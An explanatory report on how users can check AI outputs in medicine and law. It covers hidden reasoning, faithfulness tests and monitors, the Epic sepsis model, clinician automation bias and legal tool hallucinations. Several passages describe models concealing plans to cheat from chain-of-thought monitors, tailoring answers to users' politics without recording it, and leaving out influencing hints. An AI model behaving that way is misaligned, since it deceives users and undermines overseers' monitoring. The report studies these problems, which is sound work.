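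Anthropic uses a second model to summarise the reasoning, and the first model never receives the summary. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the key ideas, but customers can't confirm this without the original. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells access to Claude and warns in its guide *Extended thinking* that the summarising model's prompt may change.

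The patient would therefore be reading the work of two models, each with its own instructions. If the rule about stocked medicines is missing from the summary, the first model may never have written it down, or the second may have cut it. If summaries for similar questions change from one month to the next, the cause could be a new prompt for the summariser rather than a change in the advice.

### Why providers withhold the full text

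Rivals could train on a model's full reasoning if providers showed it. The answer to a mathematics problem may give another developer only a single number to imitate, while the full working shows how to reach it. Anthropic's guide gives only "preventing misuse" as the reason for withholding the full reasoning, though the company's classifiers for distillation show that it worries about this kind of copying.

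The other reason for hiding the chain of thought is to keep it useful for monitoring. A model that is about to cheat on a task may write down its plan there, where the provider can look for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring among the company's safeguards. If customers could read the text, they would probably complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and the provider would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable ones. That training could teach the model to leave out its plans to cheat while it continues to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats the effect of such training as an open question and raises the concern that models might write differently if they know someone is monitoring them.

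The risk of copying hardly justifies withholding a note such as "this answer covers only medicines in stock", because a rival would learn nothing from it. The concern about monitoring is mainly a reason not to train the model to make its reasoning look good. A provider could show the reasoning and still not do that, although hiding it removes the temptation. Monitoring by the provider doesn't help the patient, who sees neither the reasoning nor what the monitor found in it.

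### Plausible and faithful explanations

A *plausible* explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the answer. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, the chatbot might write that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, that the patient needs another way to ease the pain, and that a heat pack won't interact with warfarin. Each step makes sense, but the explanation is unfaithful if the chatbot suggested a heat pack because a rule kept it from discussing other painkillers.

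Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting, to show how working can be useful without being a faithful explanation. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each number from the earlier ones:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

If the program writes down only its results, a reader sees 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The program needed all of those numbers, but they don't show how it combined them. It could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. The record would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and the program would still answer 42. A chain of thought might similarly omit most of the calculation, or use words to stand for something other than what a reader would take them to mean.

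Researchers often overlook this distinction. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. The Catalan example shows that a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Experiments with planted hints

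Researchers usually can't observe what caused an answer, so they add a possible cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C.
3. If the model switches to C, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the best-known early test, from 2023, which found that models changed their answers because of cues that didn't appear in their written reasoning. Researchers had prompted those models to write out their reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned such cues much more often than other models.

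Models still often failed to acknowledge hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For one kind of hint, the rate across all the models fell to 35.5%.

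These rates depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The search may have counted some passing mentions, but a user who saw only the answers would probably have missed most of the acknowledgements. Young suggests that the models suppress what they know. A simpler possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the gap between the reasoning and the answer was about as common after short reasoning as after long.

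Hints in exam questions are rather artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by giving 15 open-weight models information about the user's preferences. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the information indicated the user's politics. It appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool, such as an email search. Some versions stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

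The researchers counted an answer only if it took a side and the same model had taken no firm side without the information. They then calculated how often models tailored an answer without recording the decision in their reasoning:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those where the reasoning records the decision)

For example, if half of the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records that decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) are tailored to the user with no record of the decision.

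In every model, unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. A hospital chatbot that looks up a patient's records gets information through a tool, so its reasoning may be less complete than tests with hints in the user's message suggest. A Claude model judged the transcripts. A second judge, from OpenAI, confirmed the main patterns but found more recorded decisions for every model, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates.

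Prompts didn't reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. This slightly eases the concern that models will write differently when monitored, but a sentence in a prompt puts much less pressure on a model than training does.

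The researchers also tested how much the full chain of thought helped another AI detect tailoring. They used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when given the conversation, the answer and the chain of thought. Removing the chain of thought lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user's message, and caused no clear drop when the preference came from a tool. The chain of thought helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, slightly more, raising its score by 0.020 to 0.027.

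Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the current hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those companies withhold the full text of their models' reasoning, which also prevents most outsiders from measuring how faithful it is.

### What the full text could tell a user

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that critics ask too much of chains of thought. Its researchers agree that nobody should take everything in the text at face value, but their experiments suggest that it might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A model can follow a simple hint without writing out its reasoning, but it may need to write down a complicated plan to carry it out.

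Even an imperfect chain of thought would give the patient things to check, which might include a wrong dose, an arithmetic mistake, or a drug the model considered and then dropped. If the rule about stocked medicines appeared there, the patient could ask the hospital whether it exists.

The absence of any mention would tell the patient less. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule changes half of the chatbot's answers about painkillers, and that the reasoning never mentions the rule when it has no effect. If *m* is the share of affected answers whose reasoning mentions the rule, then the chance that it affected an answer whose reasoning doesn't mention it is

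chance = 0.5 × (1 − m) / (0.5 × (1 − m) + 0.5)

The chance falls from 50% to 9% with the acknowledgement rate of Young's best model (89.9%), but only to 38% with that of the worst (39.7%). The patient wouldn't know which rate was closer to that of the hospital's model, and models may acknowledge a hospital rule more or less often than a hint in an exam question.

Some interventions would leave no trace in the reasoning text. If a router sends the question to a cheaper model, that model's reasoning about painkillers will contain no sign that another model should have answered. If an output filter removes a sentence after the model has finished reasoning, the reasoning can't show the removal.

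The full text can also be very long. At the ratios measured for OpenAI's models in 2025, a 200-token answer would come with 5,000 to 9,200 tokens of reasoning. Few patients would read that much, so its value to them depends partly on how well people find mistakes in a model's reasoning.

### Whether people find mistakes in the working

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's working on arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. The researchers kept only questions where all six versions reached the correct answer, then planted one error in some versions. Participants had to say whether the working contained an error and, if so, in which step.

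| Format | People who preferred it overall | Planted errors located | Correct working wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step working | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| The majority answer from several attempts, with its working | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan followed by a solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
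| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plain working gave the best results, though slightly more people preferred the version with a plan. A provider that chose the format users said they liked could therefore make checking harder.

The study was small: each participant judged each format only once in this part, so the two error rates for each format come from about 50 judgements in total. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only the last two formats, which makes the comparison uneven. The working averaged fewer than four steps, and people who can find an error in four steps may not find one in several thousand tokens of hidden reasoning.

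*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested different kinds of error. The researchers gave each of 800 participants one picture with a short scenario, an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. In some cases they had altered the reasoning by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, whether they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

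| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none, the missing step raised the figure by only 24 percentage points. Participants were also answering a direct question about errors, so a patient reading casually would probably notice fewer. Some people may have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

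People reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "it is evident that", compared with 50.4% when it used tentative words such as "might". Their trust in the system hardly changed. A provider could therefore make users less likely to catch errors by training its model to sound more certain, even if its claims stayed just as accurate.

An AI that checks another AI's reasoning is less likely to catch omissions than other errors. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found 30% to 68% of the missing steps, but 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Telling the checker to look for omissions raised its detection rate to 90%, but it then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations. The difficulty of catching omissions matters because they were the most common error in the reasoning that the models produced on their own. The study's rates may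 not apply to questions about medicines, because the explanations were about moral judgements, which have no agreed right answers.

### Evidence that users can open

Both experiments asked people to find faults in text written by the same kind of system that gave the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, instead let all participants click to open the two passages of evidence that an AI had used. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight factual claims each, with the AI's verdict on whether the claim was true and how certain the AI was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

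64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants cited the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen, which probably explains part of the difference, though participants may also have taken a fact-checking task more seriously.

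Explanations seemed to replace some of this reading. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used correct or wrong verdicts. Overall, people used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Some participants used the explanations to spot where the AI had misread a passage, which they could do only because they could also see the passage.

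The experiment shows that people will open evidence when it takes one click, and that many still accept a wrong verdict afterwards. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't establish that it improved anyone's decisions.

A wrong explanation can still persuade by being clear, confident and consistent. A medicine's leaflet is written independently of the chatbot, so it can contradict the chatbot's answer. A patient can check the claim "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" much more easily when the answer links to the relevant page of the leaflet.

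In the experiment, the researchers chose which passages to show, removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider them reasonably reliable. Several participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and some treated a passage as credible because it contained statistics. In a commercial product, the provider or deployer controls this choice through the system that finds and ranks the evidence. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, particularly when the documents are long.

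The hospital's chatbot could support its advice with two genuine passages about ibuprofen. The patient could open both and confirm every word, but neither would mention naproxen. The chatbot could make this omission easier to find by naming each source and linking to the full document.

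## Evidence from medicine

In the United States, software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if the clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. Congress added this condition to section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2016, years before doctors began asking language models for advice.

### The independent-review test

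Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations about it, without replacing their judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

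The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the four criteria in its current, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For the fourth, it recommends a plain-language account of what information the software uses, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and how well the software performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician when patient information is missing. These recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software.

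One tool in the guidance suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but not exactly which parts of the patient's record the tool uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables led to a recommendation. The FDA would regulate this tool as a device, and would also regulate one that ranks treatments for depression if the clinician can't read the full studies behind the ranking.

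Developers can therefore keep such things secret if they accept FDA oversight. The test also depends on what the software lets doctors do, so a tool can pass even if busy doctors never open the studies it cites.

Drug-interaction checkers for clinicians can qualify, and so can tools that show which medicines are on a formulary, the list of medicines a hospital stocks or prefers. The FDA wants the interaction checkers to link directly to a trusted, current source.

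The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so the hospital's chatbot for patients can't use it. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, although under other policies it may choose not to enforce the rules.

### Urgent decisions and language models

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however much its developer discloses, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the information. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

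The agency is concerned about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt.

The guidance doesn't specify the level of urgency that is too high. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the January revision moved the urgency limit from the third criterion to the fourth without settling this. The FDA also didn't ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

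The guidance doesn't mention language models, and it mentions "AI/ML techniques" only once, as an example of an approach that a developer might describe to clinicians. A tool that runs on a language model therefore has to meet the same four criteria as any other tool.

Some of these tools could plausibly pass. If one matches a patient's record to a treatment guideline and shows the passage, the doctor can read the guideline and disagree. The FDA also considers it helpful to explain how the model applied its logic to the particular patient. That seems harder for a developer to do, since a model's own account may be unfaithful. A deployer that builds on someone else's model may also lack the facts about its training. The guidance doesn't cover system prompts or routing, which could change the advice after the developer has written its description.

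### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has required developers to describe their tools but is about to stop. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data and its measured performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers could show this information directly or put it behind a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their hospitals and software developers to show them the source attributes.

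Less than two years later, ONC dropped the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit office, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, and the attributes remain compulsory until then. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage these tools' risks. The whole rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and is expected to save $1.55 billion.

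ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. When it proposed the removal, it had cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness and the White House's wish to deregulate AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Most public comments opposed the removal. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

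ONC is probably right about how doctors use the attributes at the bedside, but its critics are right that those doctors were never the main readers. Nonalgorithmic argues that hospital committees used the attributes to decide whether to buy a tool, and could later compare its performance with what the developer had promised. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though small hospitals may have little power to insist on it. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's device rules, so the FDA won't require the information for them.

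The attributes describe a tool as a whole. A hospital can learn from them that a drug company paid for the tool or that the developer tested it only on younger patients, but not that a router sent one doctor's question to a cheaper model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large maker of health record software, released a proprietary model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

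Researchers often judge sepsis prediction models by the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the same model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

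The model was a regression, essentially a weighted sum, and Epic told reporters in 2021 that administrators at customer hospitals could see the formula and its inputs. But the hospitals lacked independent evidence of how well it worked on patients like theirs, and many hospitals install such tools without testing them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives several possible reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can look accurate while giving them little new information.

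The Michigan researchers found the problem by comparing the model's scores with what happened to the patients, which is a correctness check on a large scale. They didn't need Epic's training data or code, so Epic's secrecy couldn't prevent the check. But it took a research team, thousands of patient records and about three years from the model's release, and a doctor who sees a few sepsis cases a month could not have done it.

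Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to follow by hand than a weighted sum, and it lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that led to sepsis |
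|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, although it is harder to interpret. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, held up reasonably well this time. The researchers got them in a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic, so a doctor elsewhere would have had trouble finding them.

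Even an accurate AUROC wouldn't have been enough for a hospital to predict how the model would perform there. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet four out of five of its flagged visits were false alarms because so few of its patients had sepsis. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. This left out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

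Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally and suppress repeated alerts. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The FDA's test assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will catch bad ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested a similar assumption. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with AI predictions, including some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw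 an explanation of the prediction, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

Clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Sound AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. These heatmaps should have revealed the bias because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they reduced the loss in accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance. This type of AI is now old, and heatmaps are poor explanations because they show which areas influenced a prediction but not why. Written explanations might help clinicians more, but they might also be more persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

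*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case. The other group received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six.

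The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Half of the second group's cases had no planted errors, so the drop in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. The trial was small, and doctors with real patients may be more careful, but they also have less time. The results give little support to the idea that training doctors to be sceptical is enough.

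### Citations that don't support the answer

A doctor short of time may check only whether an answer cites a respectable source. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources models cite support the statements they make. They put 800 medical questions to several models, split the answers into single statements, and had another model compare each statement with its cited sources. That model's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

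Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Newer models may well do better.

These two figures suggest that bad citations tend to occur together in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, 76% of answers with four statements would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁴). A doctor who finds a citation that doesn't support its statement therefore has good reason to check the others in that answer.

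An unsupported statement can still be true, and the study didn't test whether the answers left out anything important.

### One dosing recommendation

In a hypothetical case, an 80-year-old woman has a blood clot in her leg. She weighs 60 kg, and her blood contains 1.6 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The hospital's language-model tool recommends 60 mg of the injected blood thinner enoxaparin every 12 hours.

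The drug's US label gives a dose of 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, but only once a day if the patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute. The usual formula for a woman is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

For this patient, the formula gives (60 × 60 × 0.85) / (72 × 1.6), or about 27. She should get 60 mg once a day, so the tool has recommended twice the correct daily dose, which could cause serious bleeding.

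| Check | The doctor at the bedside | What needs the hospital or provider |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes, with the label and the formula | The hospital can measure the error rate over many past cases |
| Completeness | Partly, by comparing the answer with the label's warnings | The hospital can look for omissions caused by its own prompt, and the provider for those caused by its rules |
| Provenance | No, beyond any model name on the screen | The hospital knows its own settings, but only the provider knows everything that acted on the request |
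| Repeatability | Barely, by asking again | The hospital can rerun the same cases every week, and the provider can keep an old version available |

The most important check is whether the dose is safe for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can do this in about a minute, whatever the provider has hidden, but has to think of it first. If the tool explains that 60 mg is 1 mg per kilogram for a 60 kg patient, the arithmetic is right, and a tired doctor may not go on to consider the kidneys.

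Asking the tool again does little to reveal an error. If the tool forgets the kidney adjustment in 5% of such cases, a doctor who asks twice has a 90% chance of getting two correct answers. But a hospital that runs 60 similar cases has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The hospital would need to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model, and the provider may not announce every change.

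As with the missing naproxen, the doctor can't tell from the answer why the tool left out the adjustment. The right dose is the same whatever the cause, but the hospital needs to know whether the cause was its own prompt, which it can rewrite, or a provider's routing, which it can't repair.

It isn't clear whether the FDA would regulate this tool. Its guidance counts software that gives a specific treatment directive as a device, and a single dose might be such a directive. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA might also decide that treating a clot is too urgent for the exemption. It considers an insulin-dose calculator for patients time-critical, as well as a tool that recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin.

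### Hidden shaping and ordinary error

None of these studies isolates the effect of a provider secretly shaping outputs. The sepsis research concerns a proprietary model that performed badly, but there is no sign that Epic secretly altered its scores. The citation study measures ordinary errors.

The experiments by Jabbour and Qazi come closer, because the researchers planted faults without telling the clinicians, as a provider could. But both experiments compared wrong advice with sound advice, so they measured the harm done by bad advice, which would presumably have been similar if the faults had been accidental. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to give every doctor the same altered answers and tell only half of them that the provider had altered them. In the e-book experiment, researchers did something similar by adding "Sponsored" labels to a persuasive chatbot,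 but the result might be different for doctors choosing treatments.

Hidden shaping has happened in medicine, though the best-known case didn't involve a language model. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a maker of health record software, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in exchange for alerts meant to increase opioid prescriptions. To doctors, the alerts looked like neutral clinical advice. They could have compared each alert with treatment guidelines, but they couldn't have learned from the alert itself that a drug company had paid for it. A truthful statement of who funded the alerts would have warned them, but a company that takes kickbacks has a strong incentive to hide them.

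Payment can also give providers a motive to shape AI outputs in ways that outsiders can't confirm. Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The AI vendors earn part of their pay from the savings when requests are denied. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure was 84% after human review, based on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. These rates don't show whether the vendors tuned their systems to approve too few requests, the systems were simply inaccurate, or they were built to leave doubtful requests to people.

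## Evidence from law

Lawyers are in a better position than doctors to check an AI's advice, because they usually have days to do it and the documents that settle most legal questions are public. If a research tool cites a court decision, the lawyer can read the decision itself, which is the same whichever model found it.

Some faults take more work to find. A cited decision may exist but hold the opposite of what the tool reports, or a later court may have overruled it. The hardest fault to find is a missing precedent that would defeat the client's case. As with the missing naproxen, the answer doesn't show the gap, so the lawyer has to search again. In the United States that usually means going back to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw or to LexisNexis. The decisions are public, but each company controls its own search system and its warnings about overruled cases.

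### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters launched AI research tools in 2023 and 2024. The tools use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for these claims.

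Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't select the ones the tools answered badly. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exams, and 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise.

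The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
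| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools.

These rates are out of date. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool before the paper came out. Many of the questions also targeted known weaknesses, so the tools may have done better in everyday use. However, the scoring was lenient about omissions. An accurate answer to only part of the question still counted as correct, even if it missed an important precedent.

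Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited the case in which Missouri's supreme court had struck that law down. Both citations lead to real documents, so LexisNexis's promise about links holds in a narrow sense, but a lawyer who only checks that a case exists would miss both errors. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

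### Missing citations to overruled cases

In many answers, Westlaw's AI tool stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. This fault may have come from a deliberate design choice. Westlaw marks a decision with a red flag when it is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first, then added citations and suppressed any that carried a red flag.

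For example, the tool described an exception to a rule about when certain courts can decide a whole dispute. The wording came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The decision appeared only in a list of search results below the answer. If the citation and its red flag had been beside the sentence, a lawyer would have known at once to distrust it.

If the researchers are right, a filter meant to keep bad law out of the answers removed the warning but left the bad law in. They inferred this from the answers and couldn't inspect the software, so the cause may be something else. A careful lawyer would also be suspicious of a legal claim without a citation, whatever the reason.

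### Who gets tested

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' first three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the researchers had published initial results on the other products.

Vendors' control over testing also limits a newer comparison, published in October 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. Half of each score depended on accuracy, and an answer counted as accurate only if nothing in it was incorrect. All four products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's press release on Business Wire lists the tool's accuracy as 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. The tools had more trouble with questions that spanned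 several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

The lawyers' score shows that traditional research also produces errors. But the results don't cover the products most lawyers use, because all the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published. When vendors can withdraw after a test, the published scores will tend to make the market as a whole look better than it is. The scores also can't show whether the tools have improved since 2024, because the two studies used different questions, products and scoring.

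### Invented citations in court

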